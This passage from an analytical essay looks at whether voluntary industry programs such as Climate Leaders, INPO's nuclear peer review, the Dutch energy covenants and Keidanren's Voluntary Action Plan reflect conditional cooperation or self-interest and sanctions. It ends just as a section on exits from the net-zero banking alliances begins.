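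As in Responsible Care, a company in the DOE's voluntary registry of greenhouse gas reductions could easily overestimate its peers' efforts. In 1998, 187 companies and organizations reported 1,507 projects that they said had reduced or offset emissions by 212 million tons, according to ES Magazine's *Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Emission Reductions Continue to Rise*. More than half of them were in the electric power sector. A utility could report 100,000 tons saved by a more efficient turbine even if a new coal unit added 300,000 tons elsewhere. Heo and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Lyon and Kim that found no significant evidence that the registry reduced emissions.

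Other programs covered companies outside the power industry. The EPA and the DOE jointly launched Climate Wise to encourage manufacturers to save energy and prevent pollution by whatever means they chose. Under a later program, Climate Leaders, the EPA asked companies to set specific goals for reducing greenhouse gases.

Investors seem to have taken Climate Leaders pledges seriously. In *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth*, Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn (2011) found that a company's share price fell by an average of 1.0 percent, after adjusting for market movements, when it announced that it was joining, and by another 1.1 percent when it announced a goal. Investors apparently expected members to spend money without earning it back, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies joined mainly for private gain.

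Companies were more likely to join Climate Leaders if shareholders had filed resolutions about climate change, and if company rules gave shareholders little power over managers. The second finding fits Lenox's point about weak corporate governance. Joiners also tended to have better environmental records, so the program doesn't seem to have attracted mainly poor performers hoping to deflect criticism.

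The share prices of joiners' competitors didn't react significantly. If investors had expected competitors to follow with costly pledges of their own, those prices might have fallen too. But investors may also have expected competitors to benefit from a joiner's higher costs, and the two effects could have canceled out.

Newer programs try to make pledges more demanding. The Science Based Targets initiative asks companies to set public emission targets consistent with international climate goals, so a company can't just choose the easiest target. Even so, companies may set targets because their peers do and then miss them. The targets work only if companies that set them cut emissions more than similar companies without them.

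Coen, Herman and Pegram (2023) come close to this test in *Market Masquerades?*. They examined 18 corporate climate initiatives, including science-based targets, among companies in the FTSE 100 (the largest firms on the London Stock Exchange) from 2011 to 2021. Each additional initiative a company took up had little or no effect on emissions from its own operations, but it had a favorable effect on emissions from the energy the company bought. Those emissions may be easier to reduce, since a company can switch to renewable electricity without changing its own plants.

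These results measure the effect of adding one more initiative, so they don't isolate the effect of science-based targets. Coen and colleagues also measure emissions relative to sales, which means an oil company whose sales double because of higher prices would halve its ratio without cutting emissions.

Earlier studies of CDP, which asks companies to disclose their emissions, disagree about whether disclosure leads to reductions. Coen and colleagues describe one that found lower emissions among participants and another that found no such benefit. In a third, participation helped only companies that already had their own systems for managing emissions.

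## Peer review among US nuclear operators

Through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the companies that run American nuclear plants inspect each other, and once a year their chief executives hear every plant's grade. Members of Responsible Care and Climate Challenge, by contrast, could see who had joined but not how hard the others were working. INPO is probably the best-known example of industry self-regulation that seems to have worked.

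In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict regulation, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and within a year or so every utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) quotes Joseph Rees's book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), in which officials remember each utility behaving like an "island unto itself" before INPO. Rees thinks the utilities united partly because of the threat from unsafe operators among them.

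### How the Institute works

In 2010, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, an inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they also watched operators train in a simulator. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could employ inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

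INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. At a conference, usually in November, INPO's president gathered the chief executives alone and told them all the grades. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterward, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 in front of everyone and didn't mention the others. Utilities sometimes offered to lend staff to a weak plant.

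INPO has no legal authority over utilities, as GAO's *NRC's Relationship with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) points out, but it can rely on two organizations that can penalize them. One is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to plants and the cost of interruptions. By 2010 it charged less for sites with the best INPO grades. It also required a utility that left INPO to show how it would get equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left, but the insurer's board would probably have discussed canceling the coverage of one that did.

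The other is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can close a plant. INPO notifies the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant. Under the rules GAO described, the NRC's resident inspectors had to read INPO's reports and check that the utility had disclosed any significant safety problem. They could not keep copies of the reports or base regulatory action on them.

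INPO's officials told GAO that publishing the reports would make utilities less candid and more inclined to do only what the law required. But secrecy also reduced what the public was told about safety. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

### Peach Bottom

The usual example of INPO's power is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, run by Philadelphia Electric. In *Changing Business as Usual*'s account, INPO's complaints prompted the NRC to shut the plant, and INPO then criticized the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

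INPO's president, Zack Pate, gave a more detailed account in a letter to Philadelphia Electric's board. A senior executive at the company forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988). The table follows Pate's chronology up to the date of the letter.

| Date | What INPO did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Found declining performance and told the two top executives | Many of the same problems continued |
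| December 1985 | Inspected again ahead of schedule and gave the lowest grade, 5 | Management reacted defensively |
| April 1986 | Sent a team to check progress, and Pate met the two executives privately | The team found more problems among the operators |
| October 1986 | Inspected early again and raised the grade to 4 | The NRC shut the plant on March 31, 1987 |
| April 1987 | Formed a panel of five advisers from the industry, at the company's request | The company filed a recovery plan without properly consulting them |
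| August–September 1987 | Told a board committee that improvements were unlikely to last, and gave the plant another 5 | The company told the NRC that the problems lay mainly at the plant, not at headquarters |
| January 1988 | Wrote to the board blaming top management, and asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC | Several top executives lost their jobs |

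More than two years of private warnings from INPO did not fix the problems at Peach Bottom. The plant ran for about 15 months after the inspection that led to its grade of 5, a grade that by 2010 was supposed to trigger a shutdown.

Pate also gives a different reason for the shutdown. The company had hired six General Electric engineers to make its operators more professional. The engineers told management that operators were sleeping on shift, and when management failed to act, they told the NRC. Pate's account is more believable because he had reason to credit INPO with the shutdown instead. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) names inattentive operators, and managers' failure to identify and correct the problem, as issues behind the order. The NRC had also been pressing the company, and the NRC's chairman had met privately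 with the company's chief executive in November 1986.

INPO had warned about poor shift supervision, but it didn't learn how serious the problem was until December 1987, from interviews that the company had at first refused to show it. Witnesses described rubber-band fights in the control room and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. A team that visits for two weeks can easily miss such behavior.

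Pressure from other utilities had more effect once the plant was closed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of the largest fine in the NRC's history. The company needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant, and INPO was telling the board that the company's plan for getting permission was inadequate. Peach Bottom suggests that peer pressure can make a regulator's sanction more effective, but it is weaker evidence that peer pressure works without one.

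### Whether plants became safer

Safety improved greatly after INPO was founded, but the NRC has an equally good claim to the credit. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its 1980s level and attributes the industry's progress partly to INPO. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports the same drop in exposure and a nearly tenfold fall in unplanned shutdowns since 1985, and links the improvement to the NRC's tougher regulation.

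*Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), the most careful study of the early years, examines 5,349 periods of operation at 47 reactors between 1976 and 1991. Most unplanned shutdowns begin with a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods to stop the reaction. A scram strains the equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident.

Simply counting shutdowns per year would mislead, because reactors spent more time out of service after Three Mile Island and a reactor that isn't running can't shut down. David and colleagues instead estimated the risk at each moment of operation:

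h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(a_kj + b·x)

Here h(t) is the risk of an unplanned shutdown for a reactor that has run for time *t* since its last restart, and h₀(t) is the pattern common to all reactors. The term a_kj captures how risky reactor *k* was in period *j*, and *x* includes the time since refueling and the length of the previous outage. A run that ended in a planned shutdown counted only as evidence that the reactor had lasted that long without an unplanned one.

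Compared with 1976–1979, the average risk was 20 percent lower in 1980–1985 and 49 percent lower in 1986–1991. The decline was concentrated among the reactors with the worst early records, as we would expect if INPO focused on poor performers. Some of their improvement may be chance, since a reactor that was unlucky in the 1970s would probably have looked better later anyway.

Peach Bottom's two reactors did not improve significantly between the first and last periods. In 1986–1991 their risk was still about 95 percent of the original industry average, while the average reactor's had fallen to 51 percent. That period includes the months before the shutdown, so the 95 percent figure doesn't show how well the plant ran after INPO's intervention.

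The study can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare with, and the NRC tightened its rules in the same years. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent increase in safety regulation. The two bodies also partly replaced each other's work. GAO reports that in 1982 the NRC cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

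The best remaining test would check whether a plant improved faster after a bad grade than a similar plant with a slightly better one, but the grades are confidential. Even a clear improvement might not show cooperation. An unplanned shutdown forces a utility to buy replacement power, so utilities had good reason to prevent shutdowns for their own benefit.

### Reciprocity or sanction

INPO's private meeting is much like the confidential audit imagined earlier as a test for reciprocity. Every year, executives who had spent heavily on safety learned which of their peers had not done enough. If they were conditional cooperators, we would expect them to cut their own spending in response. There is no sign that the good operators did this as a group, since shutdowns kept falling, and some good operators offered to help the weak plants.

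This is evidence against the decay seen in laboratory groups, but it isn't a clean test of motives, because a utility that eased off would have received a worse grade itself, and later a higher insurance premium. No study seems to have tracked how individual utilities' efforts changed after they heard the others' grades.

Helping a rival can also be selfish when all operators share the consequences of an accident. Suppose an accident at the weakest plant would cost every other utility $1 billion in new rules and lost public support, and the plant has a 2 percent chance of one each year. Halving that chance would be worth $10 million a year to each of them, far more than the cost of lending a few engineers. The law also links operators financially. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) explains that part of the required $660 million in coverage for damage outside a plant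 would come from charges on reactor owners after an accident.

There were few enough utilities that all the chief executives could meet in one room, and the inspections gave them reliable information to discuss. Both would help conditional cooperators, but they also make it easier to embarrass a laggard. That embarrassment is a sanction, as are higher insurance premiums and the threat of losing coverage. The NRC seldom closed a plant, and GAO found its decisions inconsistent, but a single closure could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

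Weak price competition probably made it easier to start INPO, because a utility with regulated prices was unlikely to lose customers to a rival that spent less on safety. Weak competition seems less important for keeping standards up. About half of American reactors later passed from regulated utilities to independent power producers. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) found that safety improved after the sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai 2019) corrected problems in this kind of data and found a much smaller and less significant effect. Neither result suggests that competition made the plants more dangerous, perhaps because the new owners faced the same regulator and earned nothing from a reactor that wasn't running.

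Reciprocity may still explain some of the goodwill, such as operators lending inspectors because they expect others to do the same. But self-interest and sanctions can explain nearly everything known about INPO, and the sanctions are much better documented than reciprocity.

### The offshore-drilling counterpart

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the presidential commission on the disaster recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute modeled on INPO. Like nuclear operators, oil companies suffer from each other's accidents, and the government could make membership a condition of drilling because it controls the offshore leases.

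The commission also saw why copying INPO would be difficult. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while drilling rigs move between different geological formations and use technology that companies want to hide from competitors. The oil industry ranges from global companies to small independents, and its executives worried that joint safety work might lead to antitrust claims.

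Regulation seems to have made a large difference offshore. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both, alongside many of the same peers but under different regulators. The comparison is crude because it doesn't adjust for the type of work, but differences in how cooperative the companies were don't easily explain the gap.

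The commission wanted the new institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), which both wrote the industry's safety standards and lobbied on the industry's behalf. Industry representatives told the commission that API's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which nearly every operator could meet. API had also resisted a rule requiring companies to have a complete safety management system, and the government did not adopt such a rule until after the spill.

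The large companies moved fastest on equipment for stopping a leak. In July 2010 four of them founded the Marine Well Containment Company and committed $1 billion to a system for capturing up to 100,000 barrels of oil a day from a blown-out well. Other operators could join or buy access, and the contractor Helix offered a cheaper system that attracted many independents. Both systems limit the damage after a blowout but, unlike INPO, don't involve inspecting or grading anyone's operations.

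API said it was developing its own safety program to prevent accidents in deepwater operations, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, although the commission had wanted API kept out of that work. API also rejected the finding that the disaster cast doubt on the whole industry. The nuclear utilities had founded INPO because they believed an accident at any one of them could ruin the rest. An association that denies this kind of shared risk has little reason to make its members inspect each other.

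## Sector-wide covenants in the Netherlands and Japan

Even an industry that denies its members share any risk from one another's accidents has reason to fear a law that would affect them all. Governments use this fear in covenants, offering to hold off on a law or tax if the whole sector meets a target. The Netherlands and Japan both relied on agreements with industry to save energy in the 1990s, and companies accounting for most of their industrial energy use or emissions took part. Conditional cooperation could explain such high participation, but so could selfish firms trying to stop a law, as in the example of the bill that fails if 60 of 100 firms join a program.

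### How selfish firms split into joiners and free riders

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modeled agreements that polluters accept because a legislature might otherwise act. Most early models, including the one in Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), had only one firm, which rules out free riding. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modeled a whole industry, but one in which every firm does somewhat too little. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, asked whether some firms might do all the work while the rest do nothing.

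Suppose an industry has ten identical firms, and a mandate would cost each of them 13. The government will drop the mandate if the industry cuts its pollution by 60 units. Each unit costs 1 to cut, and the firms that join the agreement share the work equally. If the firms that join would be better off under the mandate, they abandon the agreement and the government imposes the mandate.

| Firms that join | Cost to each joiner | What happens if one joiner leaves |
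|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | The agreement has already failed, because the mandate would cost only 13 |
| 5 | 12 | The other four would have to pay 15, so the agreement fails and the leaver pays 13 |
| 6 | 10 | The other five pay 12 and carry on, and the leaver pays nothing |
| 10 | 6 | The other nine pay 6.7 and carry on, and the leaver pays nothing |

The agreement is stable only with five members. Each member would rather be one of the five free riders, who pay nothing, but it stays because membership costs it 12 and leaving would cost it 13. If a sixth firm joined, any member could leave and pay nothing, because the other five would still keep the agreement. Dawson and Segerson prove that, in general, the target can be met only by the smallest group that finds the agreement worthwhile.

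If the minimum is five firms and five are willing to do the work, a selfish sixth firm would leave, but a conditional cooperator might stay because the others are willing. Membership above the minimum would therefore be evidence of reciprocity, but a researcher would have to know the minimum, which depends on how seriously firms take the threat.

A weaker threat can increase participation. If the firms think the mandate has only an even chance of passing, failure costs each of them 6.5 on average. Meeting the target would cost nine firms 6.7 each, which is more than failure would, but it would cost ten firms only 6 each. All ten therefore join, since the agreement fails if any one of them stays out. If the chance drops to one in four, even ten firms won't cut 60 units between them, and the government can get a cut of at most 32.5 units. A weak threat therefore explains why every firm in an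 industry would sign up to an easy target at least as well as solidarity does.

The model also has a bad outcome in which nobody joins. A firm acting alone would have to pay 60 to avoid a cost of 13, so every firm waits for the others. A trade association can help by getting five firms to commit at the same time, even if it cannot punish anyone.

Free riding can raise the total cost of meeting the target, because firms usually make their cheapest cuts first. In one of Dawson and Segerson's examples, two firms emit 10 units each and the government wants a total of 16. If each firm cut 2 units, they would spend $8 in total. Instead, one firm cuts all 4 units and spends $16, because a tax would leave it worse off.

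These results assume identical firms and a threat that applies to all of them. But a government can also reward firms that join. If each member of the ten-firm agreement received a tax refund worth 7, all ten could belong and none would want to leave, because each would pay only 6. The Dutch government combined its covenants with such rewards.

### The Dutch agreements

In its 1989 National Environmental Policy Plan, the Dutch government set national pollution targets and divided them among "target groups" such as industry, agriculture and transport. It then negotiated covenants with particular industries, including base metals and chemicals. Companies wrote their own environmental plans to carry out the covenants, and local authorities used these plans when issuing permits. A company that stayed out still needed a permit, and the authority could set requirements for it directly in the permit.

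The long-term agreements on energy efficiency worked similarly. Each industry negotiated a target with the government, typically an improvement of about 20 percent between 1989 and 2000. *Energy Efficiency through Long-Term Agreements*, by Gerrits and Oudshoff, reports that the first round ran from 1992 to 2000 and produced a 22.3 percent improvement. Efficiency here means energy use relative to output, so an industry could meet its target while its total energy use rose.

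Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, because companies replace old equipment and new equipment usually needs less energy. *Do agreements enhance energy efficiency improvement?* (Rietbergen, Farla and Blok, 2002) estimates how much in two ways. It examines how companies changed their investment decisions, and it compares the recorded improvement with a model of business as usual. It concludes that the agreements accounted for between a quarter and a half of the energy savings in Dutch manufacturing. If this share applies to the whole 22.3 percent, the agreements contributed roughly 6 to 11 percentage points.

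Even this range may overstate the agreements' effect. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, reviews the study and attributes the savings to the agreements together with their supporting measures. Neither method compares members with similar companies outside the agreements. Such a comparison would have been difficult because the companies that stayed out were mostly small or in industries without an agreement.

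The government's own figures are more favorable to the agreements. According to the text of the third round, published by the Dutch enterprise agency RVO (2008), the earlier rounds produced an average improvement of 2 percent a year over 15 years. A separate agreement for companies in the European Union's emissions trading system, RVO's *Long-term Agreement Energy Efficiency ETS enterprises* (2009), gives the national average as 1 percent a year. The difference between the two rates is half of the improvement, which matches the top of Rietbergen and colleagues' range. The agreements probably account for only part of that difference, because energy-intensive companies have more to gain from saving energy than households or offices do and would probably have improved faster than average without any agreement.

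Later evaluations don't settle this either. The annual results in a Dutch presentation published by the International Energy Agency (IEA) come from progress reports that companies had to submit. An independent evaluation for the Ministry of Economic Affairs supported those results. This makes it more likely that the companies saved the energy, but it doesn't show why.

The same presentation describes the agreements as a way to refund the Dutch green tax. A company that stayed out still benefited if there was no new law, but it missed the refund. The authority could also use the company's permit to demand energy savings that it would have accepted from a member as part of a plan. Companies therefore had individual reasons to join, much as those in the 33/50 program had reason to hope for fewer inspections.

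In 1999, the government agreed to a different kind of covenant with the largest energy users. Companies promised to bring their plants up to the standard of the most efficient in the world by 2012, and the government promised not to impose further energy-saving or CO2 measures on them in the meantime. *Benchmarking the energy efficiency of Dutch industry* (Phylipsen, Blok and colleagues, 2002) describes this covenant as explicitly based on an industry's relative performance.

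Under the benchmarking covenant, each plant had its own standard to meet, so a company couldn't leave its work to another member. A company's duty also grew if the best foreign plants improved. The covenant therefore required firms to do more when their rivals did more. This resembles conditional cooperation, but a company may have complied only to keep the government to its side of the deal.

Both kinds of agreement probably did more than comparable ones elsewhere. The IPCC describes evaluations in France, Denmark and Sweden that found emissions were about what they would have been anyway. It also reports that many agreements would work better if companies that missed their targets faced a real threat of other measures. The Dutch government had permits and taxes ready to use, which may help explain the better results. However, the studies used different methods, and the IPCC warns against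 comparing them too closely.

### Keidanren's Voluntary Action Plan

Japanese companies made their commitments through Keidanren, the country's main business federation. Keidanren published its Voluntary Action Plan in June 1997, six months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol. Each participating trade association chose a target for its industry, and the plan as a whole aimed to keep CO2 emissions in 2010 at their 1990 level.

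It is debatable whether the plan was a covenant. The IPCC calls it an agreement between the government and 34 industrial and energy sectors. Kiko Network, a Japanese environmental group, points out that industry never promised the government that it would meet the target. But from 1998 government committees reviewed the results every year, and the government counted on them to help it meet its Kyoto commitment. Although industry wrote the terms, the plan worked much like a covenant in practice.

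The threat behind it was also ambiguous. Arimura, Kaneko and colleagues argue in *Political Economy of Voluntary Approaches* that Japanese governments persuade polluters to act by threatening heavier regulation. The government usually negotiates with industry in advisory councils, where the environment ministry can show its determination. But polluting companies or their associations also sit on these councils, and the economy ministry, which runs most of them jointly with the environment ministry, tends to support industry. A bill drafted this way also needs every cabinet member's approval, so one ministry can block it.

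This arrangement probably made a mandate less likely. In the ten-firm example, a weak threat leads to broad participation and an easy target. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) makes the related argument that voluntary agreements may be weak tools governments use when political opposition rules out a tax.

Participation was broad. *Overview of the Voluntary Action Plan in Japan* (Akimoto, Tokushige and colleagues, 2015) reports that the plan covered about 80 percent of emissions from industry and energy conversion. Keidanren (2021) reports that the number of organizations in its own review rose from 36 in 1997 to 61 in 2012. Other associations reported only to ministries, bringing the total to 114.

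Over the same years, the plan became more important to the government's climate policy and ministries reviewed more industries, so the growth may not mean that associations followed each other's example. The count is also of associations, which can join without asking each company to do anything new.

### Whether the targets were soft

By 2012, 84 of the 114 associations had met their targets. The table uses Akimoto and colleagues' counts. Its last column shows how many associations improved at least 1.5 times as much as they had promised.

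| Type of target | Associations | Met the target | Beat it by half or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total CO2 emissions | 29 | 22 | 12 |
| CO2 per unit of activity | 33 | 24 | 6 |
| Total energy use | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Energy per unit of activity | 42 | 31 | 11 |
| All | 114 | 84 | 33 |

Twelve of the 33 associations in the last column achieved at least three times what they had promised. An industry can beat its target through luck or an unexpectedly cheap technology, but because so many did so by this much, some of the targets were probably too easy from the start.

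Keidanren, however, says the plan shows that an agreement based on pledges and regular reviews can work, because 29 of its 61 organizations raised their targets while it was running. A higher target requires a company to do more only if the company hasn't already met it, and Keidanren's figures don't separate targets that had already been met from those that hadn't.

An association could also choose the kind of target that suited it. Kiko Network criticizes industries with efficiency targets for basing them on arbitrary assumptions about future production. The choice mattered a great deal in the 2008 recession, because a recession makes a target for total emissions easier to meet and an efficiency target harder. When a factory produces less, its total emissions usually fall, but its energy use per ton often rises because it still has to keep furnaces hot and buildings lit.

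Akimoto and colleagues tried to remove the effects of the recession and the 2011 earthquake from some associations' results. They projected production from its 1990–2006 trend and estimated how much energy it would have required. They found that 12 of 14 associations that had met targets for total emissions or energy use would still have met them. All four that had missed an efficiency target would have met it.

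The two exceptions were the makers of industrial machinery and the steel industry, Japan's largest industrial emitter. The steel federation had promised to get 10 percent below its starting level and finished 10.7 percent below, but without the downturn it would have been only about 7 percent below. Counting associations gives steelmakers the same weight as makers of bathroom fittings, so it is a poor measure of how much of the promised cut depended on the recession.

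Akimoto and colleagues also compare each industry's target with what would have happened if the industry had kept its 1997 efficiency. The carmakers' target was 84 percent of that baseline, and they reached 72 percent. The cement industry's target was 100 percent, so it could meet it without improving on 1997. The power companies aimed for 91 percent but reached 105 percent, partly because of the earthquake's effect on electricity generation.

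The cement target may reflect the industry's existing efficiency rather than shirking. Japanese plants already used less heat per ton of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, than plants in the seven other countries compared. An efficient industry has fewer cheap improvements left, so even a target of no improvement may be hard to beat. But Japan's energy efficiency had improved greatly before 1997, so its good position is due more to earlier laws and energy prices than to Keidanren's plan.

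Akimoto and colleagues conclude that companies took on some considerable costs and that peer pressure influenced their efforts. Their steel industry examples fit better with companies weighing their own costs and benefits. Companies replaced old power units at a cost of about 2,700 yen per ton of CO2 avoided, but tended to stop investing in equipment for burning waste plastic in coke ovens, which cost about 13,000 yen per ton. Peer pressure may have persuaded them to accept the smaller cost, but the analysis doesn't compare companies under stronger and weaker pressure.

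Keidanren's evaluation committee doesn't seem to have applied much pressure. It mainly judged how well industries explained themselves. According to Japan for Sustainability, the committee interviewed 16 industries about their targets for the next phase, the Commitment to a Low Carbon Society, and found that all 16 had explained their "utmost efforts". The commitment began in 2013, and Keidanren added a second phase in 2015.

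### Effects on large and small companies

A recession or an earthquake can change emissions so much that they are a poor measure of effort. In *Empirical research on effectiveness of a Voluntary Action Plan on the environment*, Wakabayashi used companies' own decisions instead. She and the economist Toshihide Arimura studied when companies set their own climate targets and whether they did so sooner once their association had a plan.

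The data come from a 2013 economy ministry survey of 2,016 companies in 41 associations. About half the companies replied. Of the 764 companies in the analysis, 508 had set their own target by 2012. Most did so after their association adopted its plan, but the timing alone proves little, because interest in climate change was growing everywhere.

Wakabayashi and Arimura therefore estimated the rate at which companies without a target set one, using the same kind of survival model that David and colleagues used to study reactor shutdowns. After accounting for company size, coverage by Japan's energy conservation law and other factors, they found a coefficient of 0.77 for having a plan. Companies with a plan thus set targets at exp(0.77), or about 2.2, times the rate of comparable companies without one.

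That was the average effect, but it depended heavily on company size. The plan roughly quadrupled the rate of setting targets among companies with fewer than 300 employees and doubled it among those with 300 to 3,000. For larger companies, the estimate was 0.75 times the usual rate, which wasn't significantly different from no effect. Wakabayashi says it is hard to claim that the plan led large companies to do anything extra, because many were already working on climate change.

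This result is disappointing for the plan's effect on emissions, which come mostly from large companies, but more encouraging about the associations' ability to spread a practice among small ones. Learning is a plausible explanation, because small companies often lack the staff and knowledge to find savings that would pay for themselves. Setting a target also takes little effort, and some of the small companies may never have acted on theirs.

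The model also includes a measure of peer pressure. Companies under more pressure set targets faster, at 1.9 times the usual rate in one version, but the 95 percent range runs from about 0.9 to 3.9. The data are consistent with anything from no peer effect to a very large one, so they don't support how confidently Keidanren and others describe peer pressure as the force behind the plan.

Wakabayashi's second analysis comes closer to testing conditional cooperation. Small companies cooperated better with their association when the plan covered more of the industry. They may have been more willing to do their part because others were doing theirs. But good leadership could also explain the result, since a well-led association would probably attract more participants and work better with its small members. The analysis measured cooperation by the companies' ratings of their associations, so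 it doesn't show that the companies saved more energy.

The survey included only companies in participating associations, so it can't show how they compared with companies outside the plan. Companies that had done nothing were probably less likely to reply. Associations that adopted plans early may also have had members that were already about to set targets.

### From the GX League to mandatory trading

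In Japan's next voluntary program, individual companies made the commitments instead of associations. The government set up the GX (green transformation) League, whose members began a voluntary emissions trading system, the GX-ETS, in fiscal year 2023. Companies chose their own targets. Those that missed them could buy credits or publicly explain the failure, so the system didn't force them to cut emissions.

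More than 700 companies, responsible for over half of Japan's emissions, took part, according to ICAP's *Japan transitions its GX-ETS to the mandatory phase*. This is a large number for a voluntary program, but the companies weren't trying to prevent a law, because the government had already announced plans for a full trading system in 2026. A company could join to learn how trading worked or to influence the rules, whatever its rivals did.

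In May 2025 Japan's parliament made participation in carbon trading compulsory for large emitters. Companies that exceed their allowance have to buy credits from others (Free Malaysia Today, *Japan enacts law obliging big firms to join carbon trading*, 2025). The mandatory phase started on 1 April 2026 and will run for seven fiscal years. It covers about 300 to 400 companies whose direct emissions average at least 100,000 tons of CO2 a year. Together they produce roughly 60 percent of the country's greenhouse gases.

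The mandatory system therefore has about half as many companies as the voluntary one but seems to cover somewhat more of the country's emissions. Some large emitters may have stayed out of the voluntary phase, but the published figures are too rough to confirm this.

The new rules are still fairly lenient. Climate Integrate (2026), a Japanese climate policy group, points out that the system has no overall limit on emissions, which makes its contribution to the national target hard to predict. Companies receive free allowances, many of them based on the performance of the most efficient producers, and the government will reduce these in stages. The system closely resembles the Dutch benchmarking covenant, except that a Japanese company above its benchmark now has to buy allowances for the difference.

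The price is also limited to between 1,700 and 4,300 yen per ton, about $11 to $27, according to IETA (2026), an association of companies involved in carbon markets. Even the ceiling is about a third of the 13,000 yen per ton that the steel industry's waste-plastic equipment cost. The rules will become somewhat stricter. According to ICAP's *Japan GX-ETS*, a levy on fossil fuel importers will start in 2028, and high-emitting power companies will have to buy allowances at auction from fiscal year 2033.

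Companies were slow to prepare for the mandatory phase. A week after it began, S&P Global (2026) reported that companies were not trading either of the two kinds of carbon credit they can use, because they were still waiting for rules on free allowances. They had until 30 September 2026 to set targets and submit their first transition plans.

Keidanren's plan may have helped industry avoid mandatory emissions trading for more than two decades, but the eventual move to mandatory trading shows that preemption doesn't last indefinitely. Once the law was on its way, firms had less to gain from continuing to cooperate. The change doesn't prove that the plan failed, since Japan had also adopted a much more ambitious climate goal, net zero emissions by 2050.

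### Dividing the target and dealing with shirkers

The Dutch agreements turned sector targets into separate company plans, while in Japan, Keidanren left each industry association to decide how its target would apply to individual companies.

| | Dutch energy agreements | Keidanren's plan | Mandatory GX-ETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the target | Government and industry negotiated it | Each association chose its own | The government sets allowances by rule |
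| How it reached companies | Through their own energy plans | However the association decided | Through each company's allocation |
| Who could identify a shirker | The government's energy agency | The association | The government, with outside verifiers |
| What a shirker risked | Losing a tax refund, or stricter permit conditions | Disapproval from other members | Paying for allowances, and penalties |

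The IPCC calls the Dutch agreements legally binding, but RVO's text describes the companies' duties as "best-efforts obligations". A company therefore had to make and carry out a serious plan, but might not be at fault if it used more energy than expected. Under the third round, companies outside European emissions trading had to write a new plan every four years, according to the IEA's *Long-Term Agreements on Energy Efficiency*. After 2013 the government added mandatory checks by RVO, which suggests that it no longer thought the companies' own reports were enough.

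In Keidanren's plan, companies gave their data to the association, which passed on only a total. Outsiders could see that the cement industry had met its target but not which companies had improved. Kiko Network's *Fact sheet of the Keidanren Voluntary Action Plan* estimates that efficiency varied considerably between cement plants, and criticizes Keidanren for not publishing figures for each plant. If one of two equally large companies cut its energy use by 20 percent and the other did nothing, the public would see only a total cut of 10 percent.

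The associations themselves could know more. In an industry with a few large producers, managers might have a good idea of what their rivals were doing, and a dominant company could press the others to contribute. Arimura and colleagues think voluntary approaches are likely to fail where there are many polluters and no dominant company to speak for them. A conditional cooperator would also find it hardest to tell whether others were contributing in such an industry. Arrangements in which rivals share data and divide up a burden may need review under competition law.

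Small companies are the most likely free riders in both systems, because an industry can usually reach its target without them. Dawson and Segerson quote a European Environment Agency survey that found that agreements made through trade associations tend to have a high degree of free riding by small and medium-sized companies. The Japanese survey is consistent with this. By 2012, 241 of the 764 companies, nearly a third, still had no climate target of their own, although all of them belonged to an association that had promised results on its members' behalf.

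## Exits from the net-zero alliances of banks and insurers

A Japanese company could ignore Keidanren's plan without leaving it, because its industry association had made the promise. Each bank or insurer in the net-zero alliances pledged in its own name and could withdraw with a short announcement. Two of these alliances collapsed between 2023 and 2025. If financial firms cooperate because others do, this influence should have been easiest to see when some members began to leave.

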